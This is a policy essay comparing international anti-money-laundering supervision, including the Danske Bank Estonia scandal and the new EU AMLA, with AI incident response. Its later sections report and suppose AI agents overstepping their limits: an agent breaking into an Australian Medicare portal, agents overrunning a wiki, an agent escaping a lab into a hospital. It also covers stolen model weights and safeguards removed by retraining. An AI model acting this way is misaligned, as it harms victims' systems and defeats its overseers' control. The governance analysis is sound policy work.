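The whistleblower ran the branch's markets department. His first email, on 27 December 2013, concerned a customer that had filed false accounts in Britain. He wrote that a bank employee had then helped the customer replace them with new false accounts.

Danske sent auditors from outside the branch, who confirmed serious problems within a few days, and one of them described a "fire raging". A branch employee told three of the auditors that the files did not name the customers' real owners because doing so could cause trouble for the customers if the Russian authorities asked for information.

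A working group of executives and managers drew up six tasks, the last of which was to decide who should tell the supervisors. The compliance department advised that nobody needed to, because "we do not yet have any suspicion of money laundering". That advice is hard to accept, since suspicion requires no proof and the auditors had found customers with hidden owners and false papers. Bruun & Hjejle found one email mentioning an informal call to Finantsinspektsioon, but no evidence that the bank had reported the matter to any regulator.

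The bank's lawyers hired consultants to investigate misconduct by staff, but two executives cancelled the investigation. The compliance department took over with a shortened list of allegations, which left out the claim that employees were colluding with customers. By October the executive board had been told in writing that the whistleblower's allegations "have all been investigated".

The directors, who oversee the executives, heard only a general account of the case in April. In June they discussed leaving the Baltic business, and the chief executive warned that hurrying could lower the sale price. Bruun & Hjejle concluded that neither he nor the directors had breached their legal duties to the bank. The Danish FSA had already reprimanded both the board of directors and the executive board in May 2018 for failing to meet their responsibilities, but it found no grounds to seek anyone's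 removal under its rules on fitness for office.

### What finally stopped it

Two forms of pressure ended the business. Finantsinspektsioon inspected the branch twice in 2014 and found that its system for monitoring customers was "effectively not working". The branch accepted one of the regulator's 35 observations, partly accepted six and rejected the rest. Finantsinspektsioon issued a formal order in July 2015.

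The other pressure came from the banks that handled the branch's dollars. Danske had kept their services by lying about its controls. About $160 billion passed through American banks for the branch's foreign customers. In the summer of 2015, the bank that handled most of these payments reviewed ten of the branch's large customers and was comfortable with just one. Danske closed nearly all of its business with foreign customers by the end of the year.

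Both pressures came in the same month, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The correspondent bank had the simpler decision because it could refuse to handle payments without proving a crime or following a legal procedure. But when another bank had left in 2013, Danske found a replacement, so a private refusal works only if competitors don't take over the business.

### Who was supposed to act?

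The supervisors did exchange information. *Exceptional release of cross border payments made by banks in Estonia*, a note from the Estonian central bank, lists 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014 as years in which Finantsinspektsioon informed the Danish authorities of its findings. The Estonian FIU had also asked the branch about 1,007 of the roughly 10,000 customers in its main foreign portfolio. But none of these messages required the recipient to decide by a set date whether the business should continue.

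The Danish and Estonian supervisors could each blame the other. The Danish FSA says Estonia's supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, had the power to stop the violations by itself. The Danish FSA's 2018 decision, *Danske Bank's management and governance in relation to the AML case*, did not assess compliance with the money-laundering rules because that was Estonia's job. Finantsinspektsioon complained, in a statement carried by EU Reporter, that the Danish FSA had "handled the bank softly".

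In 2013 the Danish FSA offered several times to join an inspection of the branch, but the Estonian regulator, Finantsinspektsioon, inspected it alone in 2014. The two regulators later disagreed over the right to inspect the branch, and Finantsinspektsioon (2019) called it misleading for Denmark to release only two letters from their long correspondence. Each regulator's account is therefore partly a defence of its own conduct. Estonia clearly had the legal power to act. It ordered the branch to improve its checks in 2007, but did not issue the order that helped to close the business until 2015. Denmark had more power over the bank's headquarters, but mostly used it to ask questions.

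Moneyval, the regional body that runs peer evaluations of Estonia, didn't raise the alarm either. In 2008 it found that the country had a "sound legal and institutional" system. In its next report, on 18 September 2014, it praised further progress, a week after Estonian inspectors had drafted their damning findings on Danske. The Danish FSA quotes both reports in its own defence, so it may have picked the most favourable lines. Moneyval was also evaluating a country, and mostly its laws, rather than a bank. But Danske's Estonian branch held 44% of all foreign customers' deposits in Estonian banks at the end of 2013, so it was a large part of the country's risk.

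### Supervisors judge two of their own

In 2018 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, to investigate whether Denmark and Estonia had broken EU law. EBA staff identified four breaches. A panel of the chair and six board members put a draft finding to the full board, where the heads of the national supervisors hold the votes.

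National regulators rejected the European Banking Authority's draft in April 2019. The votes stayed secret until October 2021, after the European Ombudsman had criticised the refusal to release them. Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* (2021) reports that 13 countries voted against the draft, 12 abstained and only France voted in favour. Denmark and Estonia both voted against it even though the case concerned them, but without their votes it would still have failed by 11 to one.

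The board had a serious legal argument. In the European Banking Authority's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), a letter to the Commission, the chair wrote that many members thought the older directives were too unclear to support a finding of breach. Members also acknowledged failings "with the benefit of hindsight". The Danish FSA (2019) read the vote as a decision that it had not broken EU law.

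The 12 abstentions are harder to explain by the law alone. A supervisor may abstain rather than condemn Denmark because it might need Danish cooperation later or has a similar bank at home. One vote can't prove this motive, but it does show the weakness of asking supervisors to set a standard that others could later apply to them. FATF evaluators face a milder form of the same conflict.

### The EU's remedy

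The EU has since created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), based in Frankfurt. It began work in July 2025 and took over the EBA's duties on money laundering at the start of 2026. Its work this year has been preparation, such as drafting common rules and developing a method for choosing the firms it will supervise. In 2027 it is due to select about 40 high-risk financial firms that operate in at least six EU countries, and it is due to supervise them directly from 2028. It will be able to inspect them, give them binding orders and fine them.

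National supervisors will remain responsible for all other firms. If a national supervisor fails to deal with serious breaches, AMLA can ask it to act and, if it still doesn't, seek the Commission's permission to take over supervision. AMLA's chair and five other full-time members will decide cases involving individual firms. National supervisors, who decided such cases by vote at the EBA, will only be able to give their opinion.

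This would have fixed the divided responsibility in the Danske case, but perhaps not the false information. AMLA will choose which firms to supervise directly based partly on the risk that remains after their controls, and in 2012 the branch's controls looked good on paper. The branch was also a small part of a large and mostly ordinary bank. AMLA's inspectors will therefore need to read customer files themselves, including those in languages that staff at headquarters can't read.

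### The lesson for AI incidents

For each developer, governments should agree in advance which one authority must decide how to respond to an incident, and by when. Every other authority involved in an incident should know which one that is. If an American developer's agents were overrunning an Austrian wiki, for example, the AI Office might have a day to decide whether to demand that the developer stop them. If it missed the deadline, Austrian authorities should be able to make that demand. Whoever is in charge should also examine the agents' logs directly, because a developer's headquarters may unknowingly repeat a wrong answer from the team that ran the test.

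## Does the system reduce crime, and what does it cost?

Governments built the anti-money-laundering system to reduce crime by making it less profitable. More than 35 years later, nobody can say with much confidence whether it has worked. Critics usually point out that authorities recover 1% of criminal money or less, but that figure is less reliable than it looks and doesn't measure some of the benefits the system might have. The costs are also hard to count, and many of them fall on people who have never laundered money.

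### How much criminal money do governments recover?

A recovery rate is the money authorities took divided by the money criminals earned or laundered. The best-known estimate, about 0.2%, comes from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The report used American government data showing that 38 countries had seized about $3.1 billion in money-laundering cases in 2010 or the latest year available. It divided that by the $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of the world's output, that it estimated criminals had laundered in 2009, based on pooled earlier studies.

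The figures for money seized and money laundered are both rough. More than 80% of the seizures were in North America, which may mean that American agencies seize far more than others or that other countries keep poor records. UNODC's range for the amount laundered, $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion, alone puts the share seized anywhere from 0.13% to 0.26%. Still, seizures would have had to be five times as large for that share to reach 1%.

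UNODC contrasts this with drugs, where authorities seize over 20% of the opiates produced and over 40% of the cocaine, and asks whether launderers are really so much smarter than traffickers. The contrast is a little unfair, because a trafficker can replace a lost shipment fairly cheaply near the source but can't replace confiscated profits that way. Farmers earned only about $1 billion from cocaine that sold for $85 billion.

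Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that less than 0.1% of criminal earnings are intercepted. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes the rounded figures of about $3 billion intercepted out of $3 trillion. Pol divides by everything criminals earn, whereas UNODC divides by the part they launder, so Pol's rate would be lower even if both used the same seizures. The $3 billion is also very close to UNODC's figure from a decade earlier, so the two estimates may not be independent. Pol acknowledges that the data are poorly validated and that the findings cannot be definitive.

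### Working through the European estimate

The European figure is higher, and its method is easier to follow. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) concluded that 1.1% of criminal profits in the EU were confiscated from 2010 to 2014. The calculation had four steps:

1. Europol asked national asset recovery offices how much their countries had confiscated after final court decisions. Fifteen gave figures, though not for every year.
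2. It averaged the answers, leaving out the highest and the lowest, and got €38.8 million per country per year.
3. It estimated that confiscations equalled 0.009% of the responding countries' GDP. Applying that share to the whole EU gave about €1.2 billion a year.
4. It divided this by €110 billion, a research project's estimate of what illegal markets in the EU earn each year.

The second step matters most. In 2013, 14 offices responded, and one reported confiscating €3,991 million. The average of €54.1 million that Europol published for that year leaves out the highest and lowest figures and covers only the other 12 offices. Those 12 confiscated about €650 million in total, so the full total was about €4.6 billion, nearly four times Europol's annual estimate for the whole EU. Across the five years, the largest respondents accounted for about 85% of the money reported.

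| Confiscated per year | Criminal earnings per year | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| €1.2 billion, Europol's estimate | €110 billion, illegal markets | 1.1% |
| €2.6 billion, everything the offices reported, 2010–2014 average | €110 billion | 2.4% |
| €4.6 billion, everything they reported for 2013 | €110 billion | 4.2% |
| €1.2 billion | About €480 billion, using UNODC's figure of 3.6% of GDP for all crime | 0.25% |

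Europol left out the largest figures because some offices had supplied running totals instead of one year's confiscations, which may count the same money several times. But if those figures are sound, Europol excluded most of the money that European courts confiscated. The last row probably errs in the opposite direction, because UNODC's 3.6% is a world average and criminal proceeds tend to be larger relative to GDP in developing countries.

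Timing adds to the uncertainty. Assets covered by a final court decision were typically frozen three to six years earlier. Some countries also return property to victims before the case ends, which means it doesn't count as confiscated. A country that repaid every fraud victim quickly would therefore look worse on this measure.

In every row of the table, criminals keep more than 95% of their earnings. The figures are good enough to show that recovery is low, but too imprecise for a government to judge whether its policy is improving. The European Commission nevertheless relied on Europol's rates in a 2020 report on confiscation, as Wahl notes in *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime*.

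*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites a 2025 estimate from an industry coalition that crime earns $3.6 trillion a year, of which criminals launder $2.7 trillion. These sums are 3.6% and 2.7% of world output, the same shares that UNODC published in 2011. The coalition may have applied the old percentages to a larger economy instead of collecting new data.

### What compliance costs

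Pol estimated that banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times what authorities recover. Penalties cost businesses another $8 billion. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) gives a lower figure for financial institutions alone, $206 billion in 2023.

Fracassi and colleagues put the cost of compliance at $200 billion to $400 billion, citing research by Forrester Consulting. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which published that research, sells compliance software and so has an interest in showing that compliance is expensive. These totals probably include some work banks would do anyway, since a bank that never checked its customers' identities would lose a lot of money to fraud. But they leave out what governments spend on FIUs, investigators and evaluations.

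The system also affects trade and investment. Fracassi and colleagues compared countries that had just had a FATF evaluation with similar countries that had not. The FATF sets its schedule years in advance, largely according to when it last reviewed each country, so the timing should have little to do with the country's economy. Trade fell by 3.7% on average over the four years after an evaluation, and foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%. This is probably because a trading company has to get many small payments through its bank's checks, while someone building a factory goes through them once and values a cleaner financial system.

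Trade fell less where an evaluation brought a country's controls closer to those of its trading partners, which is an argument for common rules. Exports fell more than imports. Some of the lost exports may have been fictitious, like the Singaporean ovens that the Spanish restaurants paid for, because false export invoices are a common way to bring dirty money into a country.

### Deterrence and detection

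The amount of money police recover is a poor measure of deterrence. Suppose a launderer charges a drug dealer 10% to clean €1 million. New checks force the launderer to set up more companies and bribe more people, and the fee rises to 25%. The dealer now keeps €750,000 instead of €900,000. The police have recovered nothing, but drug dealing has become less profitable, and some dealers may give it up.

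If the system were reducing crime on a large scale, laundering should be getting harder or more expensive. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence of either, or of a decline in laundering. Launderers don't publish their fees, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. But the lack of any sign is discouraging after three decades of stricter rules.

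A study of Colombia that Fracassi and colleagues summarise is more encouraging. It found that criminals put less money in banks when enforcement became stricter. But the banks then had less to lend, and businesses with no connection to crime received fewer loans.

The better-supported defence of the system is that financial intelligence helps solve other crimes. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter's review, describes American findings that bank reports often add details or corroborating evidence to cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers. The IRS figures are consistent with this, since a bank or other business had already reported the main suspect in most of the agency's criminal investigations. However, a suspect who handles a lot of cash would probably appear in some report anyway, so the figures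 don't show that the reports changed the outcome.

Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, tested one link in the chain, using EU data on reports from 2006 to 2014 and on convictions in the years that followed. They assumed the relationship

*convictions* = *A* × *reports*ᵇ

where *A* and *b* are numbers estimated from the data. If *b* were 0.5, for example, a country would have to quadruple its reports to double its convictions. At first the data fitted such a curve, with *b* below 1, so each extra report seemed to help less than the one before.

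But reports per person rose by almost 240% on average over the period, and convictions tended to rise too. Anything else that grew over those years, such as police interest in financial crime, could have produced the same pattern. When Jensen and colleagues allowed for a common trend over time and for lasting differences between countries, the link between reports and convictions was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Convictions were rare and some countries' data were missing, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It also counts only convictions for laundering, so it leaves out cases where a bank's report helped to convict someone of another crime, such as drug trafficking.

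Fracassi and colleagues found that in the four years after an evaluation, countries detected 31% more money-laundering cases than the comparison group, but they found no measurable change in drug prices, overdoses, human trafficking, corruption or fraud. They reasonably suggest that better controls deter some crimes but expose others that police would have missed, so the two effects can cancel out in the statistics. Criminals may also take more than four years to adapt, or may move their money to a country with weaker controls. The 31% figure also calls for some caution, because a government under review has a reason to open cases it might otherwise have left alone.

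Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the American system an "obvious improvement" on having no rules, but say it falls far short of what is possible. The first judgement is plausible, because without rules a bank clerk would have no duty to question a trafficker who brought in a suitcase of cash. But nobody can observe a world without rules, because almost every country has adopted the standards. Fracassi and colleagues compared countries that had just tightened their controls with countries that also had controls, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen if the rules disappeared.

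The available evidence indicates that the system helps investigators and probably increases detection. Its effect on the amount of crime is unknown, partly because of how governments set it up. Pol, like Halliday and colleagues, complains that governments have never set a specific, measurable goal for reducing crime. The FATF now rates countries on results, but *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018), an earlier article by Pol, objects that many of these "outcomes" are really activities. For instance, a country can open more investigations without crime falling.

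### Customers whom banks drop

The de-risking that can follow a grey-listing is part of a wider pattern in which banks drop whole groups of customers instead of judging each one. Between 2011 and 2018 the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth, according to researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, even as the value of the payments grew. The banks withdrew most from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money, which suggests that anti-money-laundering rules played a part. Bank mergers and low profits did too, and many of the countries the banks left were never very profitable.

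Migrants are among those affected, because the companies that send their wages home need bank accounts. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many such companies in Britain, including Dahabshiil, a major channel for money to Somalia. Dahabshiil temporarily blocked the closure in court and later settled. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, more than a quarter of the money-transfer companies that responded said they had lost access to banking services. Some of their customers send cash by courier instead, which investigators find much harder to trace.

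Whole countries can have the same problem. South Sudan has struggled to obtain international finance and has received less development aid because it could not meet the FATF's standards, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's summary. For poor countries, this comes on top of the cost of trying to comply. Fracassi and colleagues found that wealth and size were the main predictors of compliance, probably because even a small country needs an FIU, supervisors and trained investigators. U4's research briefing *The participation of low and middle-income countries* cites a United Nations office's finding that some African countries rushed through laws under threat of sanctions. They later failed to carry out these laws for lack of money, expertise or political will, so they bore the cost of a new system without getting much protection from it.

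A person may never learn why a bank turned them away. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* warns that AI could make this worse, because software can flag someone for fitting a pattern in data from several countries, rather than for a single payment that they could explain. Biased data could also make some groups or regions look suspicious more often than they should.

The rules have also affected punishment. Judge and Kashyap cite research showing that American prosecutors in the 1990s often added money-laundering charges to minor drug cases, which led to much longer sentences. Congress had wanted to reach people who handled the drug trade's profits, but prosecutors also used the law against people near the bottom of the trade.

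Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between catching launderers, protecting civil liberties and giving everyone access to a bank. If a refugee with no passport asks for an account, for example, the bank can accept weaker proof of identity and risk helping a criminal, monitor every payment and invade the refugee's privacy, or refuse the account. Judge and Kashyap think the present system is inefficient enough that governments could improve it a good deal before having to make such choices.

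### Charities and civil society

In October 2001 the FATF adopted a special recommendation on non-profit organisations, which it described as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by people financing terrorism. Some terrorists had used charities, but the recommendation applied equally to orphanages, football clubs and aid groups in war zones.

Banks became wary. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad reported trouble with financial services. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts, but a delay can do serious harm when the money is for food or fuel.

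Some governments found the rule useful for other reasons. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law, which it presented as a response to the FATF, giving the interior ministry wide powers to inspect associations and to suspend officials who faced terrorism charges. That month, weeks before a national election, Uganda's FIU had the accounts of two prominent civil society groups frozen over alleged terrorist financing. The groups denied the accusation, and the authorities lifted the freeze after the vote. The FATF had not asked for either measure, but its standards gave both governments a respectable justification.

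The FATF began a study of such unintended consequences in February 2021 and published a summary that October. It identified four problems: banks dropping whole groups of customers, people being shut out of the financial system, undue targeting of non-profits, and restrictions on human rights such as due process. It attributed much of the harm to governments and banks that had misapplied its standards. This is partly true, but the standards themselves had encouraged suspicion of charities. The FATF grey-listed Turkey that same month, which put pressure on the government to tighten its controls, but it also urged the government not to disrupt legitimate non-profit work.

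The FATF had already dropped the words "particularly vulnerable" in 2016. In 2023 it revised the rule again, telling countries to identify which organisations are at risk and apply focused, proportionate measures to those. In 2025 it changed other standards to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers. These changes took much longer than writing the original rule, which took only weeks. They won't stop a government determined to silence its critics, but they make it harder for that government to claim that the FATF required it to.

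### The lesson for AI incidents

Governments should decide how to judge an AI incident response system before it starts work. Two useful measures would be the time from detection to a warning, and from the warning to containment. In the Australian case, at least 29 days passed between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email. Developers could improve their scores by recording detections late, so reviewers should also measure how long each incident went unnoticed. They should also count how often false alarms cut off legitimate customers, and ask small developers and poorer countries what taking part costs them. A government that used an incident alert to shut down a critic's AI tools should have to justify that to the other members.

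## Where does the comparison break down?

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies build advanced AI and run it on commercial infrastructure around the world. Wagman ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a FATF group on risk, so she knows the system well but may be inclined to think highly of it.

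Her proposal is mostly about regulation, with shared norms, expert panels and penalties. The comparison has other weaknesses when applied to incident response, but it can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that many of their uses of the analogy don't depend on close similarity. It is also useful to know why a policy that worked in one field would fail in another. Seven differences matter most for AI incidents.

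### Developers would be reporting themselves

A bank that reports a customer for suspected money laundering risks little, because the suspicion falls on the customer and the law protects the bank if the customer sues. If OpenAI reports that its agent has broken into a health portal, the company is the suspect, the main witness and the owner of the evidence. A safe harbour like the banks' would protect it from lawsuits over the report, but not from liability for the break-in, which is its main worry.

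A small calculation shows how this changes the incentives. Let *R* be what a developer loses by reporting an incident, in penalties, lawsuits and customers. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders discover an incident the developer has hidden, and *F* an extra fine for hiding it. Silence costs *p*(*R* + *F*) on average, so a developer that cares only about money will report if

*F* > *R*(1 − *p*) / *p*

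Suppose reporting costs $10 million. If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in ten, the fine has to exceed $90 million. If they would discover half, anything over $10 million is enough. A fine large enough to make a bank report everything may therefore not be enough to make a developer do the same. Governments can do a lot by making discovery more likely, for example by protecting whistleblowers, or by making honest reports less costly.

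The comparison with banking does hold when a customer misuses an AI system. When hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage, Anthropic was in much the same position as a bank with a criminal client. Cloud companies could also report on the businesses that rent from them. Ansari notes that Google's cloud platform keeps 60 days of prompts and responses for certain models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, regardless of the developer's own data retention policy. This gives a second company evidence of what a model did. But when a developer runs an internal test on its own system, there may be no second record.

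American aviation has more experience with people reporting their own mistakes, which they can do confidentially to NASA. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes limited immunity from enforcement as a way to encourage voluntary reporting. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed to NASA's scheme as an answer to companies' reluctance to give data directly to regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that India's guidelines also separate reporting from penalties.

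Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires an investigation of accidents and serious incidents. Its purpose is to find the causes and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame or liability. The country where the accident happened is responsible for the investigation, and the investigators must be independent of the regulator. They should publish a final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. A similar rule for AI would have put Australia in charge of investigating the Medicare breach, instead of leaving the country to wait for OpenAI's account.

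Countries obey Annex 13 unevenly. According to *Closing the Investigation Gap* (2026), a paper from the airlines' trade association, IATA, investigators had completed reports on only 63% of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023, and compliance with the rule on interim statements was below 10%. Many investigators in the Asia-Pacific region also work inside the aviation authority or transport ministry that they may have to criticise.

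The *Joint Position Paper* from IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, cites a broader count that is worse. Of 448 accidents and serious incidents from 2018 to 2022, only 160 had completed reports. In *The Safety Paradox*, Searle (2026) suggests that accidents have become so rare that many countries have lost the capacity to investigate them. Flying has still become much safer, as the accident rate fell from one per 268,703 flights in 2005 to one per 760,000 in 2025. Better aircraft and training probably explain part of that, so the trend doesn't show how much the investigations contributed.

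Banks' duty to report suspicious customers can also apply to AI developers whose customers misuse their systems. For a developer's own accidents, aviation's rule of protecting those who report is better, provided that governments pay for enough investigators. The protection should cover what a developer reveals in a prompt report, but not concealment. Otherwise, developers could hide an incident for months and then claim immunity when a journalist asked about it.

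### Nobody can freeze a copied file

A bank can freeze stolen money because the balance is an entry in its own records. But a model's parameters are a file, so a thief who copies them still has the copy after the developer finds the leak and changes every password. Published attack methods are just as hard to take back.

This matters less for most of the 2026 incidents, in which agents ran on systems their developers controlled. Someone with the right authority could have stopped the agents, much as a bank stops a payment. Money is also hard to recover once it leaves the banks, as Bangladesh found in Manila.

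Gomez and colleagues judge whether an incident is irreversible by asking whether anyone can contain it, regain control of the system, restore the technology to its earlier state and undo the effects on society. It may take only minutes to contain a runaway agent on a rented server and regain control of it, but no one can contain stolen parameters once the thief has made a few copies.

An emergency stop modelled on the payment freeze would therefore work for running agents and for stolen passwords, which their owners can cancel. When parameters or an attack method have leaked, the useful response is to warn others quickly so they can fix the weakness before someone exploits it. California's law makes this harder because it counts a theft of parameters as an incident only once it has caused harm.

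Nuclear fallout can't be recalled either, and governments have a treaty on warning one another about it. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to give notice "forthwith" when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and threaten safety in another country. This duty can apply before anyone has been hurt. The country must tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

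Governments adopted the convention five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) uses Chernobyl as an example of a crisis that led to rules which expert warnings alone had not produced.

The convention has had few serious tests, and not all the results are encouraging. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106, but no country reported a release. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels measured in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so it is debatable whether the duty to report applied. There is no equivalent of these monitoring stations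 for stolen parameters, so an AI version of the convention would depend even more on the honesty of the country concerned.

### Some models run where no company is watching

Banks are well placed to report suspected laundering because most large sums eventually pass through them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run, and uses it on a private computer may not need a comparable intermediary. Ansari points out that identity checks, licences and signed records of an agent's actions are all less effective on such a machine because they depend on a company that provides the service. The user can also retrain the model to remove safeguards the developer built in. None of the 20 measures Ansari assessed was adequate against a capable government running a model for its own purposes.

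Criminals can also avoid banks by using cash, informal dealers or cryptocurrency. But a drug dealer with cash usually wants to buy something like a flat eventually, which brings the money back into the banking system, where someone can ask about it. An attacker who wants to wreck a hospital's records can do so without ever becoming a customer of a company that could ask questions.

Some intermediaries remain even then. The agent needs an internet connection, and it may pass through a hosting company or a software registry on the way to its target. Running thousands of copies of a large model also takes more chips than most people own, so a large operation will probably rent some. Each company sees only part of the attack, but an AI incident unit could put the parts together, as an FIU does with reports from several banks.

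The comparison holds fairly well for models that developers and cloud companies host, but poorly for models on private machines. Ansari expects this gap in coverage to grow as open-weight models approach the abilities of the best closed ones. When an incident involves a model on a private machine, the victim will usually have to make the first report. An incident unit should therefore take reports from hospitals, ports and wiki moderators from the start, even though an FIU gets most of its information from regulated businesses.

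### The two countries that matter most are rivals

The FATF's system evaluates about 200 jurisdictions because nearly all of them have banks that a launderer could use. Few countries have companies that train the most advanced AI models, and the leading companies are mostly in the United States and China. Evaluating how every jurisdiction supervises frontier developers would therefore waste effort on the many that have none.

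The rivalry between the US and China is a bigger obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the US has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry, since it can regulate the industry at home if it chooses. They also argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential parameters and training methods. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, add that the great powers' interests were more closely aligned in aviation and nuclear power than they are in AI.

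Hatz recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. An agreement that asked Chinese developers to open their systems to American reviewers, or the reverse, would probably meet the same suspicion.

But a warning requires much less trust than an inspection. If an agent escapes from a laboratory in Shanghai and gets into a hospital in Ohio, China can pass on the agent's internet addresses without revealing how the model works. Wilkinson and colleagues think limited cooperation is possible in narrow areas, and they recommend diplomatic back-channels and contacts between experts for crises. Hatz cites work arguing that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted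 to stop the weapons from spreading. China and the United States are already vulnerable to each other's escaped agents.

Experts also show some sign of shared interest. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers in a programme with a co-lead from Cambridge, calls for coordinated incident reporting and joint response. Its contributors include people at Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. The document doesn't represent any government's position, so it shows only that people on both sides can discuss the subject in similar terms.

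A uniform evaluation of 200 countries would make little sense for AI. Any country can be a victim, so every country needs an office that answers warnings, and a short test message can check this almost anywhere. Only the few countries with leading developers need a closer review of whether the government can find out what a developer's agents did and stop them. Wagman calls an understanding between the US and China essential but not sufficient, and wants a broader coalition such as the G20. She is probably right that both countries are essential for enforcement. A warning network could start without them, although one without the US would have missed most of the known incidents of 2026 at their source.

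### A warning can teach the attack

If a bank's report about the florist leaks, she may lose her reputation and the police may lose their case, but if a report about an AI incident leaks, thousands of people may learn how to get into a Medicare portal. The incident report may also reveal how a developer builds or tests its models, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know.

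Trager and colleagues warn that some governments might use an international monitoring body to study rivals' most advanced companies. They note that countries are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. Hatz describes a similar problem in American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Cooperating on complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

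The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes technical remedies, such as removing names from incident details, combining several incidents before sharing them, and limiting who may open the full record. It cites industry groups in finance, energy and healthcare whose members already share security information, often with different levels of access.

These remedies work better for learning from past incidents than for responding to an emergency. A hospital that finds an AI agent in its records needs to know whose it is, and can't wait for five similar incidents to accumulate. Removing a company's name from a report also may not hide its identity, because there are so few leading developers, particularly if the report describes an unusual test.

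A better solution is to send different people different parts of the report. In the Australian case, Services Australia needed every detail of the flaw in its portal. Other countries only needed to know that an agent researching medical spending had entered a government statistics system, so that they could check their own systems. They could have received the technical details after Australia repaired the flaw.

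FIUs already do roughly this by limiting who may see an answer and how they may use it. The financial model therefore still applies well despite this difference, and is arguably more useful here than anywhere else. AI incident units would need to restrict distribution more tightly, because a government can suspend a unit from a network for leaking but can't make a working method of attack secret again.

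### No lever is as strong as the dollar

The FATF's lists draw much of their force from the fear of losing access to foreign banks, even though the measured damage is modest. Ho and colleagues identified incentives to take part as a key problem for an international AI body. Trager and colleagues proposed an answer in the same year, which has not been tried:

1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards and certifies countries that enforce them, much as the FATF evaluates countries and leaves the supervision of banks to them.
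2. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.
3. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified countries.
4. In a stronger version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to become certified.

The fourth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country usually takes political effort, so governments leave it to one another. If the restrictions are already law, it takes effort to let the country off. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

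Aviation is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because American officials can stop a country's airlines from flying to the US if they find that its safety oversight falls below international standards. China and the EU have related rules. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. But such restrictions may be easier to enforce in aviation than in AI, because an aircraft has to land somewhere and officials can see whose it is.

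The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Such controls look promising because chips are physical and a small number of companies make the best ones, but Ansari finds that the controls depend on abilities they don't provide. By themselves, they can't verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through a third country, or stop a buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips.

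Meters built into the chips could help. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and about another four years to get enough of them into use. By then, chip production may be less concentrated. Restricting access to chips is also the wrong response to the incidents of 2026, which began at American companies, because no group of affected countries can deny American developers chips that American companies design.

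**Cloud providers** can suspend an account in minutes and restore it the next day, which suits an emergency much better than a trade ban does. The threat of suspension is strongest against smaller developers and businesses that rent their computing power, and weak against a large developer with its own data centres. If governments used it against whole countries, cloud companies might drop honest customers in poor countries, as banks did through de-risking.

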